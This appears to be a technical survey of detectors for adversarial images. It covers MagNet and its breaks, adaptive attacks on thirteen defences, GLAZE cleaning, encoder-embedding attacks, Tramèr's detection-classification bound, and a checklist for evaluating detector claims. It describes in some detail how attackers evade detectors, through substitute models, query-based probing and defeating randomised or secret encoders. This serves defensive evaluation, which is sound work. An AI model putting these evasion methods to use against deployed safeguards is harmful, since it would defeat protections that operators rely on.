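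Meng took the idea from cryptography, where a secret key protects a message even if everyone knows the cipher. A good cipher has too many keys to try, and a message prepared for one key is useless with another. But autoencoders trained on the same pictures for the same task have much in common, and the attacker doesn't need to guess which one is running if a single image gets past them all. Meng assumed that images made for one autoencoder would rarely work on another, and left a theoretical analysis for later.

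In November 2017, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* showed that the assumption was wrong. In its attack, Carlini and Wagner knew the classifier's weights but not those of MagNet's autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for images that passed detection and fooled the classifier with every one of them. Then they tested these images on a MagNet with 16 other autoencoders. Each image had to make the classifier give a specific wrong label, chosen at random.

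| Images | Success without MagNet | Average L2 change | Success with MagNet | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 1.64 | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.45 |

With MagNet in place, the attackers had to change digits 37 percent more and photographs 50 percent more. For photographs, the typical change per colour value rose from about 1.4/255 to 2.1/255, which is still very hard to see. These figures probably overstate MagNet's effect, because the attackers did not tune their search. However, they had to rebuild the version for CIFAR-10 photographs from its published description, because the available code covered only the digits.

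MagNet's autoencoders for CIFAR-10 were small, with three convolutional layers that didn't shrink the image. Without a narrow bottleneck, they could probably copy many perturbations into the reconstruction. A narrower bottleneck might have made the attack harder, although the version for digits did shrink the image and still failed.

The same paper tested a related defence, APE-GAN, which trains a network to turn adversarial images back into natural ones. The attack succeeded every time and caused the network to move images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. The network also made faint lines introduced by the attack more visible.

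Meng's tests of MagNet against attackers who don't know it exists had not included attacks that keep the L1 distance small. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that such attacks, made using only the undefended classifier, easily got past MagNet on both digits and photographs. A detector that fails an adaptive test may therefore also be weaker against unaware attackers than its first evaluation suggested.

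### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner had found similar weaknesses in other detectors earlier in 2017, when they examined ten from seven papers. Three trained a second network to recognise attacks, three used PCA, and the others relied on statistical tests, blurring or random changes to the input. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. Against a fully informed attacker, five gave no protection, three gave very little, and two helped only on simple images.

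One of the ten detectors was a digit classifier with an extra "adversarial" label, trained on attacked images. It detected 98.5 percent of attacks by an attacker unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the detector succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.26 instead of the 2.05 needed without the defence. On CIFAR-10, two detectors of this type had to flag 40 percent of clean images to detect 70 percent of attacks.

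According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any researchers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including some detectors, and got around all of them. Nearly all of these defences had already passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

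Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. The developers' own tests had missed these attacks because some developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have produced a successful attack. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried, but Tramèr and colleagues had to design each one for the particular defence. They conclude that this work cannot be fully automated.

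Researchers are more likely to publish attacks that succeed, so surveys of broken defences could make defences look weaker than they are. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the thirteen defences in advance and reporting on every one. They also contacted the developers, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply. But they point out that a successful attack on one version of an idea does not prove the idea worthless. MagNet forced attackers to make larger changes than most of the ten detectors did.

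### Does a consistency requirement stop the attacker?

The main opposing evidence comes from IMPRESS, by Cao and colleagues. They studied GLAZE, which protects an artist's paintings by perturbing each one to give it the VAE code of a picture in another style. An image generator trained on the protected paintings learns the wrong style. IMPRESS removes the protection by searching for a similar image that the VAE reconstructs faithfully.

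Cao and colleagues then took the protector's side. They added a term to GLAZE's objective that penalises the squared pixel gap,

β · ‖x′ − D(E(x′))‖²,

where x′ is the protected painting. The aim was a perturbation that misleads the generator and also leaves the painting consistent with its reconstruction. The table shows how often a classifier built on CLIP recognised the artist's style in the generator's pictures, in percent. A lower figure means better protection. With unprotected paintings it was 90.8.

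| Weight β | Protected paintings | Protected paintings after IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency term | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 85.6 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 84.6 |
| 40 | 40.8 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 47.1 | 85.7 |
| 1,000 | 77.1 | 82.1 |

The protection did not survive cleaning at any weight. The best weight, β = 40, reduced the figure after cleaning by only about five points. A large weight destroyed the protection even before cleaning. The same approach also failed for PhotoGuard.

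Cao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The search may have struggled with an objective of three parts, or the aims may conflict. For the pixel gap, the conflict is real. If x′ has exactly the code of another picture t, its reconstruction is D(E(t)), so the pixel gap is at least

‖x − D(E(t))‖ − ‖x′ − x‖.

The first distance is large because the original x and t are different pictures, so an attacker limited to inconspicuous changes can make the gap small only by giving up part of the attack. An attacker who moves the code only part of the way towards t will have a smaller gap.

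The experiment gives less evidence of how severe this conflict is. At β = 40, the protection before cleaning was as good as without the extra term, but the figures do not show how far the pixel gap had fallen, so it is unclear whether these paintings would have passed a detector. IMPRESS is also a stronger opponent than a detector, because it runs its own search on every painting, while a detector only computes one score and compares it with a threshold.

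There are also signs that the search was weak. Cao and colleagues tried a method meant to balance competing aims, with the same name as Bryniarski and colleagues' method. It made the protection worse both before cleaning (48.0 instead of 40.8) and after it (83.9 instead of 81.9). The conflict between the aims could explain this, but so could a search that got stuck. Repeating the experiment with larger perturbation budgets would help show which explanation is right, because a real conflict should ease gradually as the budget grows.

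The conflict does not arise with every score. The same-encoder score compares only codes, so it allows x′ to have exactly the code of t. With the second-encoder score, the attacker targets F and can leave E's code nearly unchanged. The reconstruction then still resembles x, and the attacker's aims conflict only to the extent that the autoencoder removes the perturbation. MagNet's attackers similarly targeted the classifier, not the autoencoder, and kept the pixel gap small with a modest increase in distortion.

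### Attacks with ordinary-looking embeddings

More recent attacks also evade detectors that look for unusual embeddings. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies encoders that place images, text and sound in one shared space. An earlier attack moved an image's embedding towards that of a chosen text. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the space even when they match, so the attacked image ended up far from other images and was easy to detect. The paper's new attack aims for several suitable texts and penalises distance from ordinary images of the target.

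Zhang and colleagues used four standard anomaly detectors to rank each attacked image against 100 reference images by how suspicious it was. The table gives the average rank in percent, where 1 is the most suspicious.

| Task and attack | Nearest neighbours | Local density (LOF) | Isolation forest | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, earlier attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Classification, new attack | 35.6 | 21.8 | 71.3 | 28.7 |
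| Retrieval, earlier attack | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Retrieval, new attack | 9.3 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The PCA detector is a linear autoencoder for embeddings, and its score measures the part of the embedding that it fails to reconstruct. Against the new attack on classification, it scored more than a quarter of the reference images at least as high as the typical attacked image. The attack was easier to detect in retrieval, where the system finds images that match a text. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the detector could still catch many of the attacked images, but at 1 percent it would probably miss most of them.

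Zhang and colleagues also worked out how much an attacker gives up by staying close to ordinary images. Let Δ be the difference between the average embedding of the target texts and that of ordinary images. Let b be the largest average squared distance from those images that the detector tolerates, and let σ_I and σ_T measure how widely the images and texts are spread. The smallest average squared distance to the target texts that the attacker can reach is

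(max{‖Δ‖ − √(b − σ_I), 0})² + σ_T.

If ‖Δ‖ is 0.8 and √(b − σ_I) is 0.5, the detector keeps the attacked embedding 0.3 away from the centre of the texts. If √(b − σ_I) is 0.8 or more, the detector does not limit how close the embedding can get to that centre. The formula assumes that the attacker can place the embedding anywhere, which a perturbation budget may not allow. It also assumes that the attacker is aiming for the embedding of a text. An attacker aiming for the embedding of a fire engine photograph has no gap between text and images to cross, because the target already lies among the embeddings of ordinary images.

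The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far built from CLIP's responses to general text prompts held up better than several alternatives, but was far from perfect. The table shows its AUROC, in percent, against attackers unaware of the detector and against attackers who also optimised against it. Both tests used the same type of CLIP encoder. The "flow" attack slightly shifts parts of the picture instead of changing colour values.

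| Images and attack | Unaware attacker | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 98.9 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 99.6 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, flow | 99.9 | 76.9 |
| STL-10, PGD | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| STL-10, Carlini–Wagner | 98.2 | 81.4 |
| STL-10, flow | 99.5 | 84.1 |

Four detectors that measure distances or densities in CLIP's embedding space had average AUROCs between 65 and 75 percent in the same adaptive test. Combining many different measurements therefore seems to help. But the AUROC of 77 to 86 percent applies to one particular search, and a stronger search could lower it. AUROC also doesn't measure how many images both fooled CLIP and passed the detector.

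### Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images such as DIRE and AEROBLADE also compare an image with its reconstruction, but they flag images with a small gap between the two. An attacker has to increase the gap to evade them, whereas evading a detector of adversarial images requires keeping it small.

An attacker can easily increase the difference between an image and its reconstruction. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested three detectors on 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs. A perturbation of 3/255 or 4/255 reduced their AUROC to 50 percent or less, even though the attack used only a public VAE and none of the detectors. Directly increasing the perceptual distance between picture and reconstruction worked better than moving the VAE's code away from its original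 position, but the changes were more visible.

Pictures altered in this way might well trigger a detector of adversarial images, because their reconstructions are unusually bad. Pushing the code away raised the reconstruction error, which also supports the expectation that untargeted attacks on an encoder are easy to notice. One of the three detectors has an optional second part that measures how well a diffusion model can restore the code after noise is added. This part got better at recognising altered pictures as the perturbation grew, so a score that responds to unusual codes can partly make up for one that the attacker has manipulated.

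*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. It tested attacks meant to make generated images look like photographs and photographs look generated. The tests paired three detectors with four image generators and used 10,000 images for each generator. Attacks with full knowledge of the detector and a perturbation budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly zero for all twelve pairs.

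An accuracy near zero means that the detectors also misclassified almost all the photographs. One of the detectors, AEROBLADE, only checks whether the perceptual distance between an image and its VAE reconstruction is below a threshold. The attack must therefore have lowered that distance to make AEROBLADE classify photographs as generated. An adaptive attacker would need to do this and also fool a receiver with the same image, which the experiment did not require.

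The study attributes the weakness to the small size of reconstruction errors. It measured how much an attack changed a detector's features relative to their original size. For DIRE, the average was about 0.9, so the change was almost as large as the error itself. A detector of adversarial images that uses a VAE accurate to within about 5/255 on photographs has a similarly small quantity to measure.

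Attackers who knew neither the detector nor the generator it was trained on still reduced accuracy to between 49 and 52 percent. The detectors gave every image the same answer rather than reversing their answers, which makes the drop less dramatic than it sounds. A detector of adversarial images that failed in the same way could flag either no images or all of them, and the operator would quickly notice if it flagged them all.

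Two common defences helped little. Adding noise to each image and removing it again with a diffusion model left most detectors' accuracy under attack near 50 percent. It also lowered their accuracy on unattacked images to between 51 and 63 percent, because it erased the small errors they measure. Training on attacked images left DIRE's accuracy under attack between 0 and 3.4 percent. With the same training, LaRE², which measures errors in the VAE's code space, reached 90.3 percent for one generator and between 23 and 39 percent for the other three. The study found that attacks moved LaRE²'s features less, which may explain why training helped it more.

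### When the search fails for technical reasons

An adaptive test can make a weak detector look strong if its search for adversarial images breaks down. Most searches rely on gradients, which measure how each number in the image affects the result. The search computes them by working back from the result through every layer of the network, multiplying by each layer's weights. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this calculation can fail in autoencoders because some layers shrink signals in certain directions almost to nothing. If four layers in a row each shrink a signal a hundredfold, only a hundred-millionth of it reaches the image.

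Without a usable gradient, the search for an attack stalls, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that no attack exists. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the current image. A larger change may take the network to a point where it responds strongly, but the stalled search will not find it.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues gave the attack search additional signals from intermediate layers, so that it could continue when the signal from the final output faded. This made attacks consistently more damaging within the same budget across several kinds of autoencoder. They also found early signs of fading signals in two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Their attacks were designed to ruin the reconstruction, not to pass a detector, but a detector's score may be even more prone to this problem, because the gradient of the same-encoder score has to travel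 back through E, then D, then E again.

Other parts of a detector can block the search too. Rounding to 8 bits and JPEG compression have no useful gradient. A randomly chosen autoencoder gives a different gradient each time, so the search must average over many choices. The saturated probabilities that caused problems for MagNet's detectors can also leave an attacker with almost no gradient, which is one reason Carlini and Wagner work with logits instead. These obstacles make a careless test easier to pass without making the receiver any more reliable.

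The following checks help to distinguish a detector that resists attack from a search that doesn't work.

| Check | What a sound test should show |
|---|---|
| Raise the perturbation budget in steps | Success rises, and reaches about 100 percent when there is no limit |
| Pursue each aim separately | The search can fool the receiver when it ignores the detector, and lower the score when it ignores the receiver |
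| Vary the weight between the two aims | The reported rate is the best over a wide range of weights |
| Add more steps and new starting points | The joint success rate levels off |
| Examine the images that the search rates best | They really do fool the receiver and pass the detector |
| Run a search that uses no gradients | It does no better than the search with gradients |
| Measure the gradient after each part of the detector | It does not vanish inside the autoencoder |
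| Attack a separately trained copy of the detector | The resulting images do no better than those made on the detector itself |
| Aim for the features of a natural image | This does no better than the main attack |

Removing the limit on how much the attacker can change the image is the most revealing check, because the right answer is known in advance. The attacker can replace the dog with a clean photograph of a fire engine. The receiver then identifies a fire engine, and the detector passes the photograph if it scores below the threshold, so a search that can't find even this solution is broken.

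Suppose one detector allows joint success rates of 5, 40 and 95 percent at perturbation budgets of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255. This detector forces attackers to use larger perturbations, and the evaluator can report how much larger. If another detector allows 5 percent at all three budgets, the evaluator should suspect a fault in the search for adversarial images and repair it before reporting any result, even though this detector looks stronger.

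## What a claim of robust detection implies and requires

A reviewer can check a claim of robust detection with arithmetic before running any attacks. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust at a budget of ε can build a classifier robust at ε/2. Researchers have measured the robustness of classifiers for years, so a reviewer can compare the implied classifier with the best existing ones. If it would be far better than any of them, the detector's developers have probably missed an attack.

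### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr treats the detector and the classifier behind it as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at budget ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything. The system's *robust accuracy* is the share of clean images on which it meets both conditions.

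Now suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, and someone receives only the result, x̂. They can find the correct label as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If the system is robust on x, the search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but x′ lies within ε of x, because both are at most ε/2 from x̂. For example, if the attacker raised a red value from 120 to 124 and the search raised it by another 4, the result is 128, which is still within 8 of the original. Since the system is robust on x and accepted x′, it must have labeled x′ correctly.

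The new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the system's robust accuracy at ε. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender writes every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the recipient can detect up to two flipped bits in each group but correct only one.

The same steps apply to embeddings. Suppose x passes the detector, and every passing image within ε of x has an embedding within τ of F(x). Searching near x̂ for an image that passes, and embedding it, then gives a result within τ of F(x). A detector that fully protected a vision-language model at 8/255 would thus yield an image encoder that resists every attack at 4/255.

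Nobody could run this search exhaustively. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image can take up to 9 values, so the number of candidate images can have more than 143,000 digits. The construction shows only that a robust classifier exists and how to specify it.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an adversarial image within ε of x passed the detector with a wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of it would then have the same wrong label, including the image halfway to x. But the halfway image is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier makes no mistakes, so no such adversarial image can pass. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

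### Checking a claim against the record

Most developers report a false-alarm rate and a detection rate instead of robust accuracy. Tramèr converts them with a simple bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − classifier's error on clean images − false-alarm rate − miss rate.

The miss rate is the share of attacks that get past the detector. The bound may count an image twice, so a stronger claim may be true.

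Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known in 2022. The table shows six of the claims.

| Images | Budget of the detection claim | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
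| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The 8/255 claim is one of the two that did not exceed the record. None of the developers had announced a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks, so their detection rates overestimated worst-case performance.

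An adaptive test doesn't guarantee a believable figure either. The detector with the L2 budget of 4.0 was tested this way, with a reported error of 5 percent on clean images, at most 20 percent false alarms and at most 19 percent missed attacks, which gives the 56 percent in the table. Its developers also claimed robustness on handwritten digits at an L2 distance of 8.9. This is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

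A claim at 8/255 in 2026 has to be compared with the best classifiers at 4/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, ranks ImageNet models at that budget. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best model in the ranking correctly labels 62.12 percent of images under attack and 78.80 percent of clean images. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

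Suppose a company uses a detector to protect an ImageNet classifier that is right on 80 percent of clean images. The company claims that the detector catches 95 percent of all attacks at 8/255, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. This implies a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 20 − 1 − 5 = 74 percent at 4/255, well above the leaderboard's record of 62 percent. The detector would have to miss about 17 percent of attacks for the implied accuracy not to exceed that record.

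RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 instead. The best one has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent and labels 93.68 percent of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these two figures. A CIFAR-10 detection claim at 8/255 is therefore suspicious if it implies a robust accuracy much higher than 90 percent, and a claim at 16/255 is suspicious if it implies more than about 74 percent. The reverse construction would turn this model into a detector that works at 16/255 but rejects at least 20 percent of clean images.

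### What the argument does not rule out

The argument applies only to detectors that resist every change within the budget. A detector can reliably catch attackers who don't know about it, or who can make only a few attempts, without implying that a robust classifier exists. The search in the construction might still find an adversarial image that passes the detector, even if these attackers never would. VoteAlign's detection rates above 99 percent are compatible with Tramèr's result because none of the attacks in its evaluation tried to evade it.

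Tramèr's argument also doesn't cover every kind of change. It requires a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't have this property.

The implied classifier may also be far too slow to use, so a robust detector could exist even if nobody can build an equally robust classifier that runs in reasonable time. Tramèr thinks such a detector would still be surprising, because the construction needs no training images beyond those used for the detector, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training already reaches 100 percent robust accuracy on the training images and fails only on new ones. But no one has proved that extra computation can't help, so failing the check makes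 a claim doubtful without refuting it.

### Keeping the encoder secret

Since full robustness is hard to achieve, an operator may rely on the attacker not knowing the detector's encoder. This assumes that the attacker can neither obtain the encoder's weights nor evade the detector without them.

An attacker often doesn't need the system's weights or gradients. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers query a system, record its answers and train a substitute model on them. They can then optimise images against the substitute and rely on those images also fooling the original system. Other attacks use no weights or gradients at all, as *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) points out. If a website shows whether it accepted an upload, the attacker learns from each upload which side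 of the threshold the image is on.

Keeping the choice of public encoder secret also gives little protection, because there are only a few popular ones and an attacker can optimise one image against all of them, much as the attack on MagNet used 32 substitute autoencoders. Privately fine-tuned weights are harder to guess, and the experiment with PhotoGuard suggests that even brief fine-tuning can weaken an attack that doesn't allow for it.

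Secrecy can still make attacks slower and harder, especially if the operator hides the score and limits how often each sender can try. But a leak of the encoder's weights would end this protection, and replacing the encoder takes much longer than changing a leaked password because the new one needs training, calibration and testing. A test should therefore report the joint success rate both for an attacker with a fixed number of queries and for one who has the weights.

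### Choosing the encoder at random

An operator could instead keep a pool of encoders and pick one at random for each image. This helps only if an image that passes the check with one encoder usually fails it with the others, and if the attacker can't keep trying.

Suppose an adversarial image passes with a share q of the encoders. After k attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is

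1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 20 percent, the attacker has an 89 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Always using the same encoder for the same file doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can change one pixel to make a new file. The attacker can also raise q by optimising the image against many encoders at once.

Running the whole pool on every image and raising an alarm if any encoder flags it would stop all images with q below 100 percent, however often the attacker tried. This takes more computation and requires a stricter threshold for each encoder to keep false alarms down. The random choice mainly saves computation, but it lets through some attacks that the full pool would detect.

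Randomness also makes a detector harder to evaluate. The maintainers of RobustBench exclude randomised defences from their standard evaluation, unless the defences have provable guarantees, because they often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. Tramèr considers it an open question whether randomness at test time can produce more robust models. The proof extends to randomised detectors, so the same check applies to them.

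### Mathematical guarantees

A mathematical guarantee covers every image within the budget, including those that no search would find. For a reconstruction-based detector, a proof would have to show that, for every image within ε of x, either the image scores above the threshold or the receiver reads it correctly. The proof would have to account for the computations in the autoencoder, the detector's encoder and the receiver.

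Image classifiers with such guarantees are not very accurate. One listed on RobustBench labels 44.73 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent at 8/255. Adding the option to reject images helps about as much as Tramèr's result predicts. Tramèr compares a classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 39 percent at 4/255 to a detector that reaches 37 percent at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier reaches 33 percent and the detector 32 percent.

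Le and colleagues show how hard it is to verify several connected networks. In their semantic communication system, an attacker adds noise to the encoded picture during transmission, and a classifier labels the reconstruction. For each picture tested, they tried to prove that no combination of blurring and noise within certain ranges changes the label. Their tool, VSCAN, proved 263 of 600 such statements, found counterexamples to 291, and left 46 undecided. The networks had about 160,000 parameters in total, and the pictures were at most 32 × 32 pixels.

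The better version of VSCAN proved 150 of 300 statements with codes of 16 numbers, 13 with codes of 32, and only one with codes of 64. Longer codes made the system harder to verify but no easier to attack, since PGD found counterexamples to 106 statements with 16 numbers and 91 with 64. These attack results don't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that short codes are more secure. Qwen-Image-2.0's VAE uses codes hundreds of times longer than these, so proofs for detectors built on it are a long way off.

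A guarantee holds only under its assumptions. Le and colleagues calculated the range of noise that one type of noise generator with limited power could produce, so an attacker who uses stronger noise may still fool a verified system. A proof also applies only to the exact weights that were verified, so any update to the encoder or receiver requires a new proof.

### Signature-guided verification

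In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far presented a detector that they trained specifically against attackers who know it. It adds a second network, the *verifier*, to a classifier that stays unchanged. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images that meet three aims:

- They make the classifier give a chosen wrong label.
- They mislead the current verifier.
- Inside the classifier, they produce activations typical of clean images with the wrong label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call these typical activations a *signature*.

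The verifier learns to label these images correctly. In use, the detector's score is 1 minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. Each label has its own threshold, set to give a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent.

The attacker in the tests knew both networks and optimised each image against both. The main budget was 8/255, and a separate attack used an L2 budget of 3.0. The table shows results for ResNet-18 classifiers and counts only attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker chose. SVHN is a dataset of house-number images.

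| Images | AUROC at 8/255 | Detected at 1% false alarms, 8/255 | Passed the detector, 8/255 | Passed the detector, L2 of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 21.5% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 80.8% | 24.8% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 79.9% | 29.0% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

More than half of the successful attacks at 8/255 got past the detector, but four simpler detectors, each attacked in the same way, missed 97 to 100 percent. Most of the difference came from training against adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left this training out in one CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC fell from 81.7 to 1.0 percent. The signatures contributed less than the method's name suggests. Without them, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 83.2 percent, although the verifier labelled fewer clean images correctly.

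Image size partly explains the poor L2 results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. An L2 distance of 3.0 allows a typical change of about 14/255 per colour value in a 32 × 32 image, but only about 5/255 in a 96 × 96 image, the original size of STL-10 pictures. So the L2 attack was much stronger than the 8/255 attack on the small images, and probably weaker than it on STL-10.

These results easily pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the classifier is wrong on 7 percent of clean images and the detector flags 5.6 percent, so the implied robust accuracy at 4/255 is at least 100 − 7 − 5.6 − 57.2, or about 30 percent, which is modest enough to be believable. Ordinary adversarial training does better. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained without extra images that labels 52.48 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255 with no detector, while the classifier and verifier together handle 30 to 40 percent. The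 main reason to use the verifier is that it leaves the receiver unchanged.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a different classifier, DenseNet-121, but trained new verifiers for it. Their results therefore don't show whether a verifier still works after someone replaces the classifier.

### USAD and batches of images

USAD, which Zhou and colleagues presented in June 2026, did much better against informed attackers, but it judges batches of images instead of single ones. To set the threshold, it mixes the batch with clean reference images, splits them at random many times and measures the difference in features for each split. This procedure guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent if the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference images, but it doesn't guarantee a detection rate.

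The adaptive attacker used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to fool a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and keep USAD's measurements normal. USAD still flagged 81.8 percent of batches of 10 images, 99.8 percent of batches of 20 and all batches of 30 or more, because it combines two measurements. The spread of the features alone detected every batch of 10 under ordinary PGD, but only 18.6 percent when the attacker targeted that measurement. The features' response to added noise was harder to disguise, and detection based on it fell from 48.6 to 38.8 percent.

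An attacker can also hide adversarial images among clean ones. Under ordinary PGD, USAD flagged 90 percent of batches of 50 when 20 of the images were adversarial, but only 35 percent when 10 were. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that smaller shares of adversarial images require much larger batches. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, almost every batch of 50 contains none, and a batch that contains one will usually go unflagged. USAD is better suited to testing images grouped by sender, to find accounts that send many adversarial ones.

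Tramèr's check doesn't apply directly, since a batch can pass and still contain misclassified images. Flagging a batch also doesn't identify which of its images are adversarial. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million clean images a day in batches of 20 would have to inspect 2,500 batches, or 50,000 images, each day. Zhou and colleagues suggest passing flagged batches to a detector that judges single images, but an adaptive attacker may be able to fool that detector.

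### Evidence to require from a developer

A buyer or reviewer should ask for the following evidence in order, starting with the checks that take the least work. A detector that fails one of these may not be worth testing further.

1. A written threat model. It should name the receiver and its version, the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts, and the budget with its measure of distance. Without it, a developer can present results against unaware attackers as general protection.

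2. The implied robust accuracy for any claim about fully informed attackers. If it exceeds the best classifier at half the budget, the developer's attacks were probably too weak.

3. The false-alarm rate on fresh clean images from the buyer's own source, at the threshold that the detector will use. This guards against a threshold that suits only the developer's photographs, and against a high AUROC that hides a useless detection rate at low false-alarm rates.

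4. The attacks' success rate on the receiver without the detector, so that failed attacks don't distort the detection rate.

5. The receiver's reading of each attacked image's reconstruction. This guards against an autoencoder that copies the perturbation or replaces the picture's content.

6. Detection rates against unaware attackers, with separate figures for targeted and untargeted attacks, so that good results on one kind don't hide a weakness against the other.

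7. A test with the receiver's encoder replaced. The tester keeps the detector and threshold fixed, installs receivers with an updated encoder and with encoders from other families, and makes new attacks on each. The lowest detection rate matters most. This test reveals a detector that responds only to attacks on the encoder it was built for.

8. The joint success rate of a fully informed attacker at several budgets, along with checks that the search did not fail for technical reasons. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, compares attacks with and without access to the model's weights and treats a large discrepancy as a warning.

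9. The same adaptive test with other measures of distance. *Auto-ART* uses L∞, L2 and L1 attacks to find the worst case. A detector trained against one kind of change may miss another, as the verifier did on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 3.0.

10. Tests of any secrecy or randomness that the detector relies on. The tester should allow repeated attempts and then repeat the attack with all the weights, to show how much protection would remain after a leak.

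11. An attack by an independent team with the code, the weights and enough time to design a new method. This guards against attacks that the developers overlooked in their own adaptive tests.
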